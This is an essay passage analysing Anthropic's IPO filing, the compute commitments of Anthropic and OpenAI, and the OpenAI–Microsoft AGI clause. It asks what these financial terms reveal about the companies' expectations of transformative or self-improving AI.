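The November share sale brought in more. Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. About $79.4 billion of this went to the company before fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Several of them also sell computing or chips to Anthropic, and Google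 and AMD were partly meeting earlier promises to invest, so the $26 billion doesn't reflect seven new judgements about the future of AI.

The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims. An investor who wants 10% a year from the shares needs the company to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. Apple is already worth $5.1 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The buyers are making a bold bet that a five-year-old business will become one of the most valuable companies in the world, but that doesn't require a singularity.

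The founders sold some shares too. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of the seven planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, which accounts for all of the roughly 23.6 million that existing holders sold. At $83 a share, each founder would have received about $280 million. The sale is weak evidence that the founders doubt AI's value will explode before 2030. Someone certain of that might have waited, but people whose wealth is mostly in one company usually sell a little when they first can, and the founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away.

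### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The amendment of 2 November put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. The Standard gives the main dates, and the yearly averages are the totals divided by the number of years.

| When the money is due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
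| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Eight days later, the next amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. Anthropic also has deals that set no fixed sum, worth $150–175 billion. Older reports give lower figures, such as $518 billion in September, because they rely on an earlier draft and cover fewer contracts.

Anthropic can afford the first year. At the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected the two share sales to raise about $105 billion after fees. If its revenue only just covered its other costs, this money would pay the computing bills until about early 2029.

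After that, Anthropic's revenue has to grow. Computing cost the company about $10 billion in the third quarter, or roughly 60% of its revenue. If that share holds, Anthropic will need revenue of about $194 billion a year to pay $116 billion a year for computing. To average that much between late 2027 and the end of 2030, it would have to grow by about 40% a year from its October pace. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has about that much revenue now and grew at about that rate last year. The contracts therefore depend on Anthropic becoming a business the size of AWS within a few years, which would be an extraordinary success but not an unprecedented one.

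### What it can cancel

Most of the promises are firm. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in the September draft Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion, or had to pay it whether or not it used the computing. The terms differ by supplier:

| Supplier | Amount in the September draft | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases; neither side can cancel except after a default |
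| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | No fixed dollar commitment |

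The first four add up to $414 billion, which accounts for the 80%. The SpaceX contract has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion. If the November total includes all of it, Anthropic can still cancel about 13% of that total with three months' notice.

Such firm contracts show that Anthropic is confident in demand, because it will owe the money even if customers lose interest, but they don't show how confident its lenders are. In October, four financial firms agreed to fund a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment that a new company will lease to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Broadcom guaranteed part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion. Lenders who expected computing to become extremely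 valuable would worry less about a default, since they could seize chips worth more than the loan. But lenders like guarantees in any industry, so this is only modest evidence that they are planning for an ordinary future.

### What the dates imply

The lengths of Anthropic's contracts explain the steep fall in payments after 2030 better than an expectation that the world will change around then. The SpaceX rental ends in 2029, and leases on Google-designed chips run for five years. Nobody needs to order chips in 2026 for a data centre to use in 2035, and Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts long before then.

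Payments that run to 2045 might instead suggest that Anthropic's managers expect business to carry on much as usual. But Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If the payments in the table's second row are spread evenly, about three-quarters of the money falls due after 2028.

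Clark's prediction is compatible with the late payment dates. He was predicting a technical event, which need not set off a singularity. And a company that thought money would mean little after 2030 would have no reason to resist promising to pay in 2040. But the landlord or chip supplier has to believe that Anthropic will still exist and be able to pay. The dates are therefore better evidence of what suppliers expect than of what Anthropic expects.

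### Statements made under liability

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it believes AI will rapidly transform every part of the world economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet", according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). That is a prediction of transformative AI in almost exactly the sense used here. American courts seldom punish a company for an honest opinion that turns out wrong, but a company takes a legal risk if it states an opinion its leaders don't hold, so the statement is decent evidence of a sincere belief. However, it gives no date, and "rapidly" could mean five years or thirty.

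The economic impact that Anthropic cites is much smaller than the company's language suggests. According to Mint, Anthropic quotes an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and adds that this is probably too low. World output last year was $118 trillion, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because IDC's estimate covers several years.

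If the impact is spread evenly over the six years from 2026 to 2031, it is $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of last year's output. If it rises steadily from nothing, it reaches about $6.4 trillion in 2031, or about 5%. Potlogea and Ho use 30% a year as the threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, world output would rise by $35 trillion in the first year alone, which is more than IDC expects from AI over all six years.

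Anthropic says IDC's estimate is probably too low, but it would have to be far too low to be consistent with a singularity. If output stayed flat until 2029 and then grew by 30% in both 2030 and 2031, the extra output over those two years would be about $117 trillion, five times IDC's figure. IDC's forecast could be too low by a factor of five, but Anthropic doesn't offer a forecast of its own.

The prospectus is much more specific about risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says this concern exists within the company. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Together with more familiar warnings about regulation and a dispute with the Pentagon, these fill about 94 pages.

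Companies have a strong incentive to list every risk they can think of, because investors can't later complain that the company hid a risk it had listed. A warning in this part of a prospectus shows that the lawyers considered an event possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely the managers think it is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has been more direct in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the prospectus to sound like a normal company.

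The passage on self-improvement comes closest to predicting a singularity. According to Inc. Russia's description of the amended filing, Anthropic says its own assessments indicate that using AI in its research could bring a sharp acceleration very soon, but it has not judged any existing model to have crossed that threshold. The company promises to keep people involved in developing AI even if they are no longer technically necessary, and it is considering a rule requiring this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing AI risks.

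This evidence is better than the rest of the risk section because it includes a claim about the present. Anthropic has tested its models against a threshold and says they may be close to it. Legal caution alone can hardly explain that statement. But faster research at one laboratory is still several steps away from explosive growth in the world economy, for the reasons that Patel and Trammell give.

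### Is self-improvement the business plan?

Mowshowitz goes further and concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He reads the company as saying that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the computing contracts are largely a bet on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's use of computing gives him some support. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion of that served paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half. Customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, and each dollar spent serving them brought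 in nearly seven dollars of revenue, so the company gave up a lot of immediate income to keep its research going.

An ordinary business that didn't expect a singularity could make the same choice. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic says in the prospectus that new models drive its sales and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, a laboratory that moved its computing from research to sales would earn more this year and much less next year. Drug companies also spend heavily on research while patients wait for existing medicines.

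According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Anthropic's staff also grew by about 170% over the past year, to roughly 5,300 people, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and the company plans to spend some of the money from the share sale on hiring. A laboratory close to automating its research might still want salespeople and safety researchers, or might hire in a brief rush before full automation. The simpler explanation is that writing code was only one of the things slowing its researchers down, so 45 times as much code would not mean 45 times as much progress.

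Anthropic hasn't given a date for "closing the loop", the last step in the timeline in its *When AI builds itself*. The timeline places it after today's autonomous agents and labels it "20XX?". Anthropic's computing contracts do have dates and prices, and revenue growth far below last year's would be enough to pay for them.

Mowshowitz is probably right that Anthropic sees self-improvement as the way to win, but the contracts don't depend on self-improvement. His reading also supports the competition explanation. If Anthropic pursues self-improvement to avoid losing to OpenAI or Google, rivalry is a reason for the research as well as for the data centres.

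### Why a believer might not buy more

The newsvendor model, a standard tool in operations research, shows why Anthropic's leaders might not have ordered even more computing, even if they think AI may soon improve itself. A newsvendor has to buy papers in the morning before knowing how many people will want one, and can't return the unsold copies.

Suppose each unit costs c and brings in p if it sells. One more unit costs c for certain and earns p only if demand turns out to be high enough. If the chance of that is F, the unit is worth buying as long as

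F × p > c, or F > c / p.

The buyer therefore keeps buying until the chance of selling the last unit falls to c/p. With c = 1 and p = 3, that chance is one-third. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 units, the buyer orders 200, because demand has a one-third chance of exceeding 200. If each unit sold for only 1.5, the required chance would be two-thirds and the order would fall to 100. The higher margin doubles the order even though the buyer's beliefs about demand are the same.

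In this model, a believer and a sceptic can place the same order. Suppose a laboratory's managers see a 20% chance of an AI explosion that would multiply demand by ten, and an 80% chance of ordinary growth. Each unit of computing that would sell only in an explosion costs 1 and earns 3 if sold, so its expected revenue is 0.20 × 3 = 0.6. The managers should buy none of it, exactly as if they thought an explosion impossible. The extra computing would break even if the chance of an explosion were one third, so if the managers did order enough for one, outsiders could infer that they gave it at least that chance.

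Anthropic's real margin is hard to determine. It earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing in the second quarter, which gives a required chance of about 48%, and about $1.70 in the third, which gives 59%. But those averages include computing used for research. If new capacity went entirely to customers and earned as much as existing capacity does, the required chance would be about 15%. Anthropic's orders are therefore consistent with anything from slight to considerable belief in an explosion, depending on how it would use its next data centre.

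Growth makes mistakes expensive in a way the simple model leaves out. Suppose a laboratory sells $80 billion a year, expects its revenue to triple every year, and spends 60% of revenue on computing. It expects to sell $720 billion in two years, so it orders $432 billion of computing for that year. If the growth arrives one year late, it sells only $240 billion, which is $192 billion less than its computing bill. The laboratory may go bankrupt even though its forecast was wrong only about the date. Unlike a newsvendor, who can try again the day after a loss, a laboratory might not get a second chance, so it should order less than the model recommends.

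Buying too little computing is also costly. Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought another $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts. These cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and were a main cause of the quarter's operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

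The shortage doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers had underrated AI. A buyer who follows the newsvendor rule, and orders each unit that has at least a one-third chance of being needed, will run short a third of the time even with sensible forecasts. Being able to buy later also makes a smaller early order reasonable. If late computing costs 1.5 times as much as early computing, an early unit is worth buying only when the chance of needing it is above 1/1.5, or two-thirds.

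### Renting from a rival

Anthropic also buys computing from a competitor, SpaceX, whose xAI business makes the Grok models. Although Musk has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, the company has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing over terms that run into 2029. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the original deal was for $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice.

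Anthropic can cancel with three months' notice, so the contract's maximum value is a poor guide to its plans. Three months at the full rate costs $9.3 billion, or about 8% of that maximum. In the newsvendor example, a unit that costs 1 and sells for 3 earns 2 if customers want it. If the buyer can cancel and lose only 0.08, the unit is worth ordering whenever the chance of needing it is above 0.08 / (0.08 + 2), or about 4%. A company that is short of computing now would sign such a contract even if it had no idea what demand would be in 2029.

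The contract reveals more about SpaceX's expectations. If the first laboratory to build self-improving AI would leave all the others behind, helping a leading rival would be a terrible mistake, even for $37 billion a year. Yet SpaceX is selling Anthropic the computing capacity whose shortage Anthropic says is limiting its growth. It seems to be acting like a business with valuable equipment and a customer willing to pay for it. Google also sells Anthropic chips and computing while developing its own Gemini models, but it owns shares in Anthropic, so it would also profit if Anthropic won.

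SpaceX could expect a near-term singularity and still rent out its computing. It may have more chips than xAI can use well, and the rent could pay for a much larger system of its own later. If SpaceX keeps the right to leave on 90 days' notice, it could also take the computing back when it needed it most. A company that expected a decisive moment would insist on that right, though a cautious company might want it anyway.

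The same right should worry Anthropic if it expects such a moment. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from June, Rolfes (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3–5 billion, and the contract has grown since then. Anthropic has some protection because Claude runs on "all four major chip families", according to co-founder Tom Brown in a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026). It could probably find other computing eventually, at some expense. But in a close race to build self-improving AI, losing months of work could matter far more than $5 billion, and Anthropic has accepted that risk to serve its current customers.

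## OpenAI's contracts, investors and definition of AGI

OpenAI is harder to judge than Anthropic because it has not published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, so outsiders can't look up which contracts it could cancel, as they can with Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments. Most of what they know about its plans comes from leaked forecasts. OpenAI's legal terms are more revealing. For nearly seven years, its agreement with Microsoft set out what would happen if OpenAI built AGI, and the two companies kept renegotiating that part.

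### Plans, contracts and bills

Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. In February 2026, an unnamed source told Reuters that the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion through 2030. Days later, PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* cited a report that the company forecast $665 billion over five years. By July, the forecast was $856 billion through 2030, according to an investor presentation described in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

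The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030 may partly reflect a shorter period. Still, anyone who took the larger number as evidence that OpenAI believed in AGI would have had to explain the drop. The later increase came with a higher forecast for 2030 revenue, which rose from more than $280 billion in February to $350 billion by July.

The July presentation also shows how much of the plan depends on investors. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $262 billion of costs besides computing. In billions of dollars, that leaves

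840 − 856 − 262 = −278.

OpenAI has to raise the missing $278 billion or already have it in the bank. In May it expected a shortfall of $305 billion.

Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the share of its sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion of that at the end of June, about three months' worth. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, which would take more than ten years to use at the present pace. The contract makes sense only if OpenAI's use of Azure grows a great deal.

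| Figure | Amount | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | Microsoft's annual report |
| Azure contract | $250 billion | Contract, announced October 2025 |
| Amazon cloud contracts | $138 billion | Contracts, announced November 2025 and February 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | Unnamed source and press reports |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 and 2030 | $36 billion and $350 billion | Company projections, July 2026 |
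| Computing through 2030 | About $600 billion | One unnamed source, February 2026 |
| Computing through 2030 | $856 billion | Company projection, July 2026 |
| 30 gigawatts of capacity | $1.4 trillion | Altman's public statement, 2025 |

Even figures for past years can be hard to compare. Reuters' source said that OpenAI spent $8 billion in 2025, but *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $34 billion. The smaller figure is probably the cash OpenAI used beyond its revenue, and the larger one its total costs.

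Several announced deals have changed or slowed. OpenAI's $500 billion plan to build American data centres with Oracle and SoftBank, called Stargate, ran into disputes over leadership, ownership and financing, according to The Tech Portal's *Amazon's potential $50Bn OpenAI investment tied to IPO and AGI milestones* (2026). OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, but is on track to use up that money by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. In September it was in early talks about another round at more than $1.2 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*. That headline gives the projected shortfall of US$278 billion in Singapore dollars.

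### How AGI entered the contracts

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their money, which Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* describes as almost no limit. In the company's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and that it might never make a profit. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

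The first part of that warning is what a careful lawyer would write for any risky company run by a charity. The remark about money is more unusual, and it suggests that somebody at OpenAI took a radically different future seriously enough to mention it to people who might later sue. But OpenAI gave no date, and the investors put their money in anyway, so either they didn't think a world without money was very likely or they expected to be paid before it arrived.

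The contract for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, included terms about AGI. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing. Its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and from then on Microsoft would have no rights to the new system, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explains. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item in The Verge.

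A court would struggle to apply that definition, because it would have to decide which work counts, how to measure its value and whether a system that needs occasional help is "highly autonomous". In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a definition that was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, a total of about $100 billion.

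Most of that sum was probably Microsoft's. In January 2023 its managers told the board to expect a total return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, plus inflation, until OpenAI had met it. Four increases of 20% would bring it to

92 × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion.

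If the AGI threshold rose with the investors' entitlements, OpenAI would have needed larger profits to reach it as those entitlements grew. Under this definition, Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to pay it in full. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argues that the clause favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was far from making a profit and was already handing over 20% of its revenue. However, OpenAI's systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, so the company might have claimed that ability before earning the money.

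The companies rewrote the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

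OpenAI also moved to ordinary shares, without the cap on returns. It had explained in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. A company that expected to build self-improving AI first and leave everyone else behind would have had little reason to write that. But OpenAI also needed to raise far more money, so this may not have been its only reason for removing the cap.

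In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause from their contract. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity. The new terms also removed the expert panel and any duty to announce AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract, so the timing had little to do with AGI.

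### What a lawyer would write for an unlikely event

Contracts often provide for events that nobody expects, such as wars and earthquakes, because writing a clause costs little. Suppose Microsoft would lose $50 billion if OpenAI declared AGI under bad terms, and that better terms would cost $10 million in legal fees. The fees are worth paying if the chance of such a declaration is more than

10 million / 50 billion = 0.02%.

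The existence of an AGI clause therefore shows very little about what the companies expected, but the clause's details might show more. If AGI seemed likely during the life of the contract, both sides would want a test they could apply, a neutral judge and rules for payments already under way. A lawyer who thought AGI was remote could accept a broad definition and leave any dispute to the courts.

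By that standard, the 2019 clause looks like provision for a distant possibility, while the October 2025 version looks like preparation for something that might really happen. The later agreement even limited how much computing Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI. But Microsoft's financial interest had also grown, from a $1 billion investment in 2019 to a holding worth about $135 billion by October 2025. The larger sum would justify more careful drafting even if the chance of AGI hadn't changed.

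OpenAI's own board controlled the trigger for the AGI clause, so Microsoft had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI to escape an expensive contract, whether or not it had built it. Microsoft could therefore fear the clause without believing in AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The person added that Microsoft no longer feared OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause".

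The right OpenAI gave up in April is better evidence. Under the October terms, it would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new revenue once the panel verified AGI. Now it pays through 2030 whether or not it reaches AGI. The share is 20%, and OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, so it would owe $70 billion for that year if the cap didn't reduce the bill. If its managers were sure that the panel would verify AGI by the end of 2029, they gave up a saving of up to $70 billion. The deal was a good one if they expected verification much later or never, because the payments would now stop in 2030.

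The April agreement counts somewhat against the view that OpenAI's leaders were confident of early AGI. But they may have accepted worse terms because they badly wanted to sell through Amazon, or because they expected the panel to be slow. The cap is secret, and it may be low enough to make the agreement attractive regardless of when they expected AGI.

Microsoft's concessions also suggest that it didn't expect AI to start improving itself soon. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of its frontier research methods to Microsoft, except those that Microsoft needs for its products. Under the October terms, this research had included models that OpenAI kept for internal use. If AI were about to start improving itself, those methods and internal models would be the most valuable things OpenAI had. Microsoft gave them up but kept the right to sell finished products.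 It still owned about a quarter of OpenAI and was free to pursue AGI by itself, so it could still benefit from a major breakthrough.

### Amazon invests and OpenAI rents

OpenAI's agreement with Amazon is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and rents them out through AWS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* and Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, the money moves as follows:

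1. Amazon pays $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI.
2. OpenAI adds $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract with AWS, and agrees to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.
3. OpenAI pays AWS for the computing. If it spreads the new $100 billion evenly, it pays $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover the first four years.
4. Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue and the rest of the contract as part of its order backlog, which helps it justify building more data centres.

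The headlines add up to $150 billion, but Amazon is risking much less than an outside investor who put in $50 billion. Suppose Amazon makes an operating profit of 39% on the new contract, about what AWS makes on its business as a whole. The contract would then bring Amazon $39 billion of profit over eight years. Leaving aside the delay in receiving it, Amazon would break even if its shares in OpenAI ended up worth only

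50 − 39 = $11 billion.

The size of an investment is weaker evidence of how strongly the investor believes in AI when the deal is circular. Amazon could rationally pay $50 billion for OpenAI shares that it thought were worth far less, as long as the investment brought in business that it wouldn't otherwise have had. An outside investor would need the shares themselves to be worth $50 billion. Lee describes the deal as a trade of capital for computing demand and cloud growth.

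Defenders of such deals reply that real customers are using the capacity. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users a week, and OpenAI's cost of running its models for them quadrupled in 2025, according to Reuters. This answers the charge that the demand is fake well, but it also changes the calculation above. If other customers were waiting for Amazon's data centres, Amazon could have earned the $39 billion from them without investing in OpenAI. In that case, it paid $50 billion because it thought the shares were worth about that much. Real demand therefore makes the investment stronger evidence of Amazon's opinion of OpenAI, though that opinion need only be that OpenAI will be a very large company.

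Customers don't yet pay for all the computing, however. OpenAI's revenue covered about 38% of its costs in 2025, according to the Financial Times' figures. The company expects revenue to cover 75% of its costs over 2026–2030, but only if annual sales grow almost tenfold. Slower growth would put its suppliers at risk. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek account of the July presentation, notes that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business rely on OpenAI's contracts for much of the revenue they expect.

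Circular deals also make endorsements hard to interpret. OpenAI chose Amazon's Trainium chip in the same deal that brought it $50 billion from Amazon. Tom's Hardware still called the choice a "notably independent validation" of the chip, on the grounds that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was not financially entangled with Amazon.

### What the investors thought they were buying

Microsoft's reasons for investing are the best documented, because Musk's lawsuit made its internal papers public. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The emails also show that the executives who approved the money worried about losing out to AWS, which supports the competition explanation, at least for the early years of the partnership.

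The return Microsoft sought fits that explanation. A $92 billion return on $13 billion is about seven times the investment, or 22% a year if it takes ten years. That is ambitious for a software company but ordinary for a risky investment. Nadella told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

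The cap on Microsoft's return also made its stake a strange way to bet on AGI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's capped return would have been less than 1% of that. Its terms would have paid very well if OpenAI became a big software business and hardly any better if OpenAI transformed the world. Microsoft may have had no choice, since OpenAI capped every investor's return. Since October 2025 it has held an uncapped stake, which would gain from AGI in a way that the old one would not.

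Nadella has publicly dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relays a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a listing. Reuters couldn't verify this. By August Amazon had paid the full $50 billion. OpenAI had filed its listing papers in June, which more likely explains the payment than a secret AGI milestone does, although Tom's Hardware describes the condition as a completed listing, which hadn't happened. The reported terms allowed Amazon to invest the full amount even if OpenAI never reached AGI. A listing would give Amazon shares it could price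 and sell, which is what an investor wants from any start-up.

Reuters describes the investors in this round as betting that closer ties with OpenAI would give them an edge over rivals. Nvidia and SoftBank invested $30 billion each. Nvidia also sells the chips OpenAI uses, so its investment, like Amazon's, buys more than a share of OpenAI's future profits.

### Advertising and the automated researcher

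OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set off recursive self-improvement. The company expects to spend roughly $122 billion on computing for research alone by 2028, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*.

OpenAI has been building a consumer business over the same period. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, list advertisements in ChatGPT, a cheaper $8-a-month subscription, a web browser and plans for consumer hardware. They also cite a report that OpenAI expects advertising to be its largest revenue source by 2030. OpenAI also entered shopping and video generation.

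On one reading, these products pay for OpenAI's research until it has an automated researcher. OpenAI could show advertisements to more weekly users than almost any other company could. Christopher reports in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* that in 2026 OpenAI shut down or delayed several side projects to concentrate on Codex, its coding agent. This gives the reading some support, because better coding agents help automate research. But Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI with its own coding agent, so a company interested only in sales would have made the same switch.

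On the other reading, OpenAI's business is its products, and AGI is mainly a story that attracts money and staff. OpenAI once saw a conflict between building products and pursuing AGI. In 2019 it said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it licensed its technology to Microsoft instead. Since then it has built many products. The October 2025 agreement excluded its consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, which suggests that OpenAI expected devices to stay valuable for years.

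The revenue forecasts fit this second reading better. OpenAI projects that its sales will grow by about 177% in 2026 and then by an average of 77% a year until 2030. Growth would therefore slow in the years when an automated researcher is supposed to arrive. Revenue of $350 billion would be only 0.3% of last year's world output, and the largest part would come from advertising, which depends on people having money and choosing how to spend it.

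Those forecasts may leave out what OpenAI's leaders privately hope for. Investors would distrust a forecast that included a singularity in 2028, and a finance department can't estimate sales after one. In an interview after the Amazon deal, Altman called AGI a "near-term thing", according to The Daily Star. The forecasts still show that OpenAI can present its $856 billion of computing as the cost of an advertising, subscription and software business.

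OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing may be a sign of more dramatic expectations. Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, CNA reports. If he gave up a chance to raise tens of billions of dollars for that reason, he presumably thinks that powerful AI is close. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting while private investors were offering money at a $1.2 trillion valuation. Some experts also suspect that the company was more worried about how stock market investors would judge its losses, according to Tom's Hardware.

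## Venture and sovereign-fund money in laboratories without products

OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales that could justify at least some of their spending. A few other laboratories have raised billions of dollars with nothing to sell, so their investors must be paying for something in the future.

These laboratories are a small part of a large market. Venture investors, who buy shares in young private companies, put $495.5 billion into AI in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights, cited in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). That was 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about 46% of the total.

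US start-ups raised $515.8 billion over the same months, and AI companies took 82.7% of it (Dominguez, *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*, 2026). Their share had been 86% in the first half of the year (PitchBook-NVCA, *Venture Monitor*, 2026). Subtracting the first-half amounts from the nine-month amounts gives a share of about 69% for the third quarter, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic raised tens of billions.

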